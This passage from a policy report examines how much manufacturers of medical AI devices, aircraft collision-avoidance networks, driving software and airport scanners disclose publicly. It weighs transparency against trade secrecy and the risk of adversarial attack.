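The FDA's guidance is not yet final. In 2026, Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, told a conference that the centre planned to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA put it on its "B-list" of planned guidance, which has lower priority than its A-list. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, had announced plans to eliminate at least half of its guidance on software and digital health. He didn't say which documents might be eliminated, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision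 Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026).

### What manufacturers publish

The summaries of real devices contain much less than the invented one. The 1,012 summaries of devices authorised up to December 2024 scored an average of 3.3 on a scale that awards up to 17 points for information about a model's development and performance. More than half included no measure of performance. The average rose by 0.88 points after 2021, when the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles of good practice for machine learning. That is less than one additional fact per device, and the principles may not have caused all of the increase.

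Loganathan and colleagues appear to find more openness because they count broad terms as disclosure. They report in their abstract that 55.8% of the 1,016 devices "disclosed algorithmic details beyond generic terms", but a summary counted towards this figure if it contained the words "machine learning", "deep learning" or "convolutional neural network". The first two terms describe nearly every modern image classifier, and the third describes most of them. Another 28.6% of summaries used only basic terms such as "AI", and 15.6% gave no detail about AI. An attacker would learn almost nothing from any of these terms.

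*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) examined 98 devices closer to the retinal example, programs that detect signs of disease in medical images or move urgent cases to the front of the queue. The search covered product websites and publications as well as the FDA's summaries. Only one of the 98 devices came with access to its training data. None of the summaries included the instructions given to the people who labelled the images, and more than half of the devices came without an explanation of how the manufacturer had decided which patients really had the disease. Without that explanation, a reader can't interpret an accuracy figure, because 95% could mean agreement with a single radiologist or with biopsy results.

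A study of 903 devices by George Siontis and colleagues, which Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, describes, looked for evidence of testing on patients. The table combines its results with those of the other reviews:

| Information made public | Devices examined | Devices that provide it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 903 | 55.9% | Hayes |
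| Any mention of cybersecurity | 168 | 54.2% | *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* |
| Sex of the patients | 168 | 43.5% | Same |
| Both sensitivity and specificity | 168 | 29.2% | Same |
| Race or ethnicity of the patients | 168 | 15.5% | Same |
| Access to the training data | 98 | 1 device | Youssef and colleagues |
| Instructions for labelling images | 98 | None | Youssef and colleagues |

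Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a device detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it correctly identifies as healthy. These measures don't apply to some devices on the FDA's list. A program that outlines organs for a surgeon, for instance, doesn't sort patients into healthy and diseased. The figure of 29.2% therefore makes manufacturers of classifiers appear to disclose somewhat less than they do.

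Counts of scientific publications differ even more. HealthDay reported that a study published in August 2026 found peer-reviewed publications for 0.9% of 1,357 devices, or about 12. Two years earlier, Youssef and colleagues had found them for 13 of 98 devices. The later study probably counted publications more strictly, because it started from registered trials. By either count, doctors will usually find no independent account of a device they use.

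The summaries contain little detail, but they have helped outsiders find problems without needing the models' weights or architecture. Youssef and colleagues used them to trace devices back through their predicates and found that some differed significantly in clinical function from the devices they were supposed to be equivalent to. Another review compared manufacturers' claims for their AI devices with the uses the FDA had authorised, and found that the claims for nearly a fifth of the devices went beyond the authorised use.

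There are also signs that faults reach patients. Manufacturers recalled 43 of the 903 devices, on average 1.2 years after authorisation. Hayes doesn't report the causes, and some may have been unrelated to the AI. Still, these recalls outnumber the recorded adversarial attacks on medical devices, so information that helps doctors notice accidental faults deserves some weight.

### Why so little is public

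Manufacturers may disclose little to protect trade secrets, to guard against attackers, or simply because the FDA doesn't require more. The reviews offer some evidence for the first explanation. Loganathan and colleagues write that many manufacturers withhold details of their algorithms, citing intellectual property. They didn't ask manufacturers directly, but refer to *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), a paper by FDA staff (Shick, Webber and colleagues). They don't mention any manufacturer that cited the risk of attack.

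The required format also explains much of what 510(k) summaries leave out. A summary exists to justify a comparison with the predicate device, so a manufacturer can meet the requirement with a table showing that both devices take the same input and serve the same purpose. FDA reviewers may still have seen results for every camera and age group in the confidential file. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) acknowledges that the summaries may lack information that some readers need.

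The omissions from the summaries are also evidence against security as the main motive. A company worried about attackers would hide its architecture and starting weights but could safely publish its error rates, as Bortsova and colleagues recommend. Yet the error rates are often missing too. Hayes reports that, among devices with a clinical study, only 28.7% had separate information on men and women, and only 23.2% had information on age groups. This information would not help anyone compute an adversarial example. Commercial caution explains the omission better, because poor results for one group of patients could reduce sales.

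If security were a common reason for withholding information, it would be odd for so many summaries to omit cybersecurity altogether, because a manufacturer could say it had tested for it without revealing anything. However, a company may have several motives at once, and one that fears attacks might prefer not to say so.

People who want more disclosure and people who want less have mostly not addressed each other's arguments. Loganathan and colleagues want the FDA to make manufacturers disclose architecture, training data and performance. They don't discuss what an attacker could do with the architecture and training data, which Bortsova and colleagues would mostly withhold. Both groups want performance made public, so they could agree on that. The FDA already recommends that manufacturers measure performance for each group of patients and each type of equipment, so publishing the results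 would take little extra work and give attackers hardly anything they could use.

Disclosure of training data is harder to agree on, because the camera brands in it matter both to a clinic and to an attacker choosing images for a surrogate model. A manufacturer could instead tell customers which cameras the device supports and publish its error rate for each, without revealing how many training images came from each hospital. That would give a clinic most of what it needs, but it wouldn't help an outside researcher explain why the classifier fails on a particular group.

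### Devices sold in Europe

According to *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* (2022), the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to supply the safety and quality information relevant to a device's users, and to write the instructions for those users. The regulation does not establish transparency as a principle in its own right. A radiologist can therefore expect to learn what a device is for and how to use it, but not necessarily how the manufacturer trained it.

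Studies of European products have found gaps like those in the United States. Van Leeuwen and others, cited in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, found peer-reviewed evidence of performance for only 36 of 100 AI products authorised for sale in Europe. Half of those 36 had shown at least a potential effect on patients' care.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products. The best, Vara, received 60.9% of the possible points and the worst 6.4%. The inputs and outputs were public for all 14 products, but a summary of the method was public for only seven, the origin of the training data for five, and the equipment that recorded the data for two.

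The lowest scores went to products without any scientific publications. Much of what the public knows about a commercial classifier apparently comes from research papers, which companies publish voluntarily and often before the product is on sale. Attackers can read these papers too, so a manufacturer that wants to keep a design secret would have to decide this before its researchers publish their first results. Omitting details from a regulator's summary later would not make the published ones confidential again.

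## What aircraft, vehicle and screening developers disclose

Governments keep the detection standards for airport scanners secret because a terrorist could use them. Aircraft and car makers also disclose more to approval bodies than to the public, but the reasons they give are mostly commercial, as with medical devices. In aviation, researchers have built public stand-ins for a safety-critical classifier so that outsiders can test ways of proving such a classifier safe.

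### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect when two aircraft are about to come too close and advise a manoeuvre. ACAS Xa, for large aircraft with pilots on board, advises climbing or descending and has become an international standard. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can advise the remote pilot to turn. Its five turning advisories are a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

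ACAS Xu finds its answer in a lookup table. Seven values describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer separated in altitude, and the previous advisory. Dividing each value into steps gives about 120 million possible states. The table holds a score for every advisory in every state, and the developers compute these scores in advance. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), two aerospace engineers at Stanford, give the rule in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*:

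Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s. R is the immediate reward, which is negative for near collisions and also for alerts, to discourage needless ones. T is the probability that the encounter will be in state s′ one step later, and the sum covers all such states. The maximum is the score of the best advisory a′ in that later state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The computer starts with every score at zero and applies the rule repeatedly until the scores settle. In flight, the system gives the advisory with the highest score.

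Even after its developers reduced it by a factor of 180, the ACAS Xu table has 600 million scores, which take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. That may be too much for the certified computers on unmanned aircraft. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table with about 600,000 weights, which take up a thousandth of the storage. The network works as a classifier because it picks one of five advisories for each encounter.

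Julian and colleagues first trained the network to minimise the average squared error of the scores, but it preserved only 72% to 74% of the table's turning advisories. The two best scores are often close together, so a small error can swap them. When the researchers put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the best advisory, the share rose to between 90% and 94%. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network did better than the table it had learned from, perhaps because it smoothed out the jumps between the table's entries. The researchers still saw significant obstacles to certifying the network.

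### What researchers did with public networks

A later version of the design splits the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 weights and biases. Together, the 45 networks have 598,725, so they take up about as much memory as the single network did.

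These 45 public networks imitate an early prototype of the ACAS Xu table. They have become a popular benchmark for verification tools, programs that try to prove a statement about every input in a range instead of testing examples. Such a program needs the network's architecture and weights, as a white-box attacker does. The early proofs covered single moments, showing for instance that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. They don't show that the two aircraft will stay apart over the whole encounter.

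Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues addressed that harder problem for five of the 45 networks in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. They set up ten encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, with starting positions uncertain by thousands of feet in some cases. Their programs computed every position the aircraft could reach if the unmanned one followed the networks' advice. The aircraft did not come within 500 feet of each other in any of the ten encounters. Another group's method had covered only 75% of the area in comparable cases. The two groups could compare their results because both had the same networks.

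Some members of the ACAS X family were unfinished and not public. Julian and Kochenderfer wanted complete systems to work on, so they built two open imitations, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, and published the code. Each table took only a few minutes to compute. For VerticalCAS, nine networks took up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table, and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

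They proved both imitations safe as long as the aircraft's accelerations and turn rates stayed within stated limits. They then relaxed the limits until the proof failed, so a regulator can see where the guarantee ends. The method can also account for pilots who react slowly and for inaccurate sensors.

Irfan, Julian and colleagues examined a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They searched about 1% of the regions into which they had divided the inputs for what amount to adversarial examples, and found that the networks were not robust everywhere. But when they simulated all the ways an encounter could develop, an aircraft that followed the advice never reached a collision. A wrong advisory can be harmless if the next one, a moment later, corrects it. Similarly, a car that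 remembers signs can make up for missing one in a single frame.

### How far the results apply to the real system

The proofs apply to particular weights, so a regulator can't accept a proof about HorizontalCAS as evidence for another product. The public versions are also simpler than the real system. HorizontalCAS assumes that each aircraft flies at a fixed speed. The 45 networks receive an exact position for the other aircraft, whereas ACAS Xu works with several possible positions, each weighted by its likelihood given noisy sensor readings. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they did not intend their ten encounters to cover every situation.

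The methods carry over to manufacturers' own networks better than the results do. A manufacturer can run a published verification program on its networks privately, then give the proof to the regulator. Outsiders can use the imitation networks to improve the tools without access to the manufacturer's weights.

These disclosures also give an attacker a surrogate, though probably a less useful one than for images. In the linear example with 10,000 inputs, an informed attacker did 100 times as well as random noise. With five inputs, the attacker would do only about 2.2 times as well. The attacker would also have to deceive the aircraft's sensors. Anyone who could do that could fake an aircraft on a collision course, and even a network working perfectly would then advise an unnecessary turn.

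Irfan and colleagues note that the official ACAS sXu table is available from ASTM or RTCA, two organisations that issue technical standards. This limits access more than a public download would, but the table serves as training data, so anyone who gets it could train a close copy of a manufacturer's private network.

### What aviation regulators see and publish

A regulator assessing machine learning has to examine the software, the training data and the validation methods, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. The developer also has to show how the system behaves when a sensor fails or conditions differ from the training data, but none of this requires the developer to publish the material.

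The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight software, worked out what such an examination might involve. Their first project used a system that guides landings by camera, and their second used one that spots other aircraft. The two projects described a development process in which the developer checks the data, the training and the finished model separately, then checks that the model still performs as promised on the aircraft's computer.

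Most of both reports is public. EASA published 104 of the first report's 135 pages, according to Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) in the second. The public extract of the second had 113 pages, compared with 136 in the full report, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). The missing parts included an appendix on whether graphics processors could meet aviation rules. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) explains that EASA withheld it for "confidentiality reasons" until Daedalean made it public in January 2024. EASA didn't say whose interests the confidentiality protected. The subject suggests a commercial concern more than a security one, since knowing whether a processor meets the rules would hardly help anyone fool a camera.

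EASA's binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025 it proposed general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them, covering technical assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the EU AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual fields of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, expected it in 2026.

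The industry's own standard is also late. Two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, have had a joint committee working since 2019 on guidelines for developing aircraft equipment with machine learning. SAE calls the document ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists it as under development.

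The drafting of the standard has been fairly open. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that anyone who registered could read the draft and comment on it. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a separate report on information security concerns for AI in aviation, planned for December 2026.

### What car makers show the authorities

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for cars in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. A manufacturer must first show the approval authority how it manages cybersecurity across the company, from design to the years after sale. It must then assess the risks for each type of vehicle, explain its protections and show that it has tested them. The authority, or a testing organisation working for it, checks a sample of these protections on a vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least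 once a year on the attacks it has observed.

The car manufacturer submits a formal set of documents to the authority and may keep additional material on its own premises, as long as the authority can inspect it. The manufacturer must disclose enough for the authority to do its checks, even if the information is a trade secret, and the authority must keep that information confidential. Buyers learn that the car passed, but aren't told which attacks it was tested against.

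The annex to the regulation lists threats such as false messages, malicious updates and the extraction of proprietary software from a vehicle, but not adversarial examples. A manufacturer could include stickers on road signs in its risk assessment, but an authority that checks only the listed threats might not ask about them. The FDA's draft guidance for medical devices is more specific on this point.

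In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts this with aviation, where developers generally involve the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) early. NHTSA more often gets involved near the end of development, so it has less opportunity to ask how a network was trained.

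Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance, and it publishes the reports. Companies can ask it to redact confidential business information, and Tesla has used this to keep its crash descriptions private. Other drivers could learn from those descriptions when the software fails, but an attacker could not use them to obtain the model's gradients, which help in designing inputs that fool it.

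### Open driving software and what authorities have approved

Several developers publish much of their driving software. What an authority approves, however, is normally a vehicle or a service, and not the public code:

| Software | What is public | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| openpilot | Code and trained networks | Sold without approval as a driving system; comma.ai, its developer, labels the code as research software |
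| Autoware | Code for a complete driving system | In 2023 Japan approved a driverless vehicle by the company Tier IV that builds on it, for a limited area |
| Apollo | Code from the Chinese company Baidu | Chinese cities have issued permits for Baidu's own driverless taxis |
| NVIDIA Alpamayo | Weights, a simulator and driving data, released in 2026 | None for the model itself, which developers adapt for their own systems |
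| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Closed | Germany approved it in 2021 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, under UN Regulation 157 |

In 2016 NHTSA asked comma.ai about the safety of a driving kit it planned to sell. The company cancelled the kit and published the software, Openpilot, about a month later. Publication replaced a regulator's review, but it also made Sato and colleagues' study of the dirty road patch possible.

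The Japanese approval shows that a company can get a vehicle authorised even if it builds on open code, but the vehicle's design may still be private. A company that starts from Autoware can train its own networks, add sensors and limit the vehicle to a mapped route without disclosing any of it. Baidu can do the same with its taxis, whose software may differ a good deal from the public version of Apollo.

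NVIDIA's release may matter more for security. The company describes Alpamayo, which has about 10 billion weights, as a teacher model, meaning that a car maker can adapt it or train a smaller network to imitate it, and put the result in a vehicle. If several car makers do this, their closed networks will all derive from the same public model. Attacks may then transfer better between those networks, as they did between pre-trained retinal classifiers, though nobody has measured this for Alpamayo.

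Other companies publish data but not models. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has released sensor recordings from its cars for research since 2019 and keeps its driving software closed. Researchers can use these recordings to build better networks, but not to find out when Waymo's own network fails.

Regulation 157 publicly sets out scenarios that a car with automated lane keeping has to pass. The National Academies committee compares this to a driving test and wants more such tests, in simulation as well as on test tracks. It also suggests that experts regularly change and randomise the scenarios so that developers can't build a system that merely passes known ones. This modest secrecy would be directed at manufacturers rather than attackers.

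### Why screening standards are secret

An airport scanner may use a classifier to mark suspicious objects in luggage or under clothing. The scanner must meet a detection standard before an airport can use it. The standard specifies which explosives the scanner must find, the smallest amount of each, and how often it must succeed. The US government classifies these requirements or restricts them to people who need them for their work. The European Commission gives its detailed requirements to governments and manufacturers but does not publish them.

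Someone who knows that a screening machine only has to detect a certain explosive above a certain weight can bring less. Bortsova and colleagues would keep evaluation results public in medicine. In screening, however, attackers can use those results to avoid detection, and passengers can't do much with them.

Secrecy about the standard still fails if an attacker can test the machine. Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues bought a used full-body scanner online, of a type once used in US airports, and reported in 2014 that they could hide weapons and simulated explosives from it. A person rather than a classifier read the scanner's images, but their experiments revealed what the secret documents were supposed to conceal. They also suggested changes to the screening procedure that would have helped, and government testers could have asked for those changes years earlier.

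The government sends its own testers, but it also keeps their results secret. In 2015 ABC News reported leaked results showing that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Most of those failures probably had little to do with software. The head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) lost his post soon after the leak, and it is hard to say whether a confidential report alone would have led to his removal.

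### The public contest of 2017

In 2017 the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security held a public contest on the website Kaggle to improve the software for body scanners, which at the time raised many false alarms. The prizes totalled $1.5 million. Contestants received scans of volunteers in different kinds of clothing and had to estimate the probability that the person was hiding something in each of 17 zones of the body.

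Showing real threats would have revealed what the TSA looks for, so the organisers used harmless objects chosen for their similar material properties. Contestants could train and compare classifiers without learning the detection standard, and the TSA could later test promising classifiers on real threats in private.

Releasing the scans helped attackers somewhat. Anyone who downloaded them could train a surrogate for a body scanner's software, which would have been hard before because people don't post such scans online. But an attacker wouldn't know the architecture or alarm threshold of the machine at a given airport, and couldn't change pixels in its image. They would have to make a physical object that produces the right pattern on the scanner, and testing it there would risk arrest.

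The contest has limits as a model for other fields. A classifier that scores well on harmless substitutes may still miss real explosives, so outsiders can't judge the version an airport uses. Clinics have no equivalent of these substitutes. A hospital could release synthetic or donated retinal photographs for a contest, but it needs results from its own patients to learn whether a device misses disease in them.

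### Secrecy for security, for trade and by default

The three industries withhold different things, and only in screening is an attacker the main reason given:

| Industry | Available to outsiders | Seen only by approval bodies | Reason given for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Research networks, imitations of ACAS X, official tables through standards bodies | The developer's certification evidence | Some systems unfinished; "confidentiality" for part of a report |
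| Cars | Some code, weights and driving data; content of some tests | Cybersecurity risk assessments and test results | Trade secrets |
| Airport screening | Scans with harmless substitutes | Detection standards, results of tests | Security |

Much of the information that aviation and car companies keep private seems to stay private by default, rather than to guard against attackers. Julian and Kochenderfer couldn't get some ACAS X systems because they weren't finished. A manufacturer meets its obligation by filing its evidence with an authority, and publishing that evidence would take more work and invite criticism. A regulator can change this with little effort by asking manufacturers to publish specific results, such as how often a sign recognition system misses a sign at night.

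Trade secrecy is harder to overcome, because the company would lose something by publishing. Confidential inspection, as under Regulation 155, gives the authority access but doesn't help researchers, who need something to work on. The ACAS X imitations and the substitute objects of 2017 both gave them that without exposing the original. Building a good stand-in takes effort, though, and in both cases publicly funded institutions or universities did the work, not a manufacturer protecting a product.

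The National Academies committee goes further, proposing an independent, publicly funded body to collect reports of crashes and near misses caused by machine learning and publish regular safety analyses, much as authorities publish crash test results. Developers could still keep their weights secret under this proposal. The committee also calls for more openness about datasets, software and models, but it doesn't distinguish between items that would help an attacker and those that would not. For example, a list of the countries and weather conditions in a car's training data would be useful to buyers and nearly useless to an attacker, while the weights of its sign recognition network would help an attacker but be of little use to buyers.
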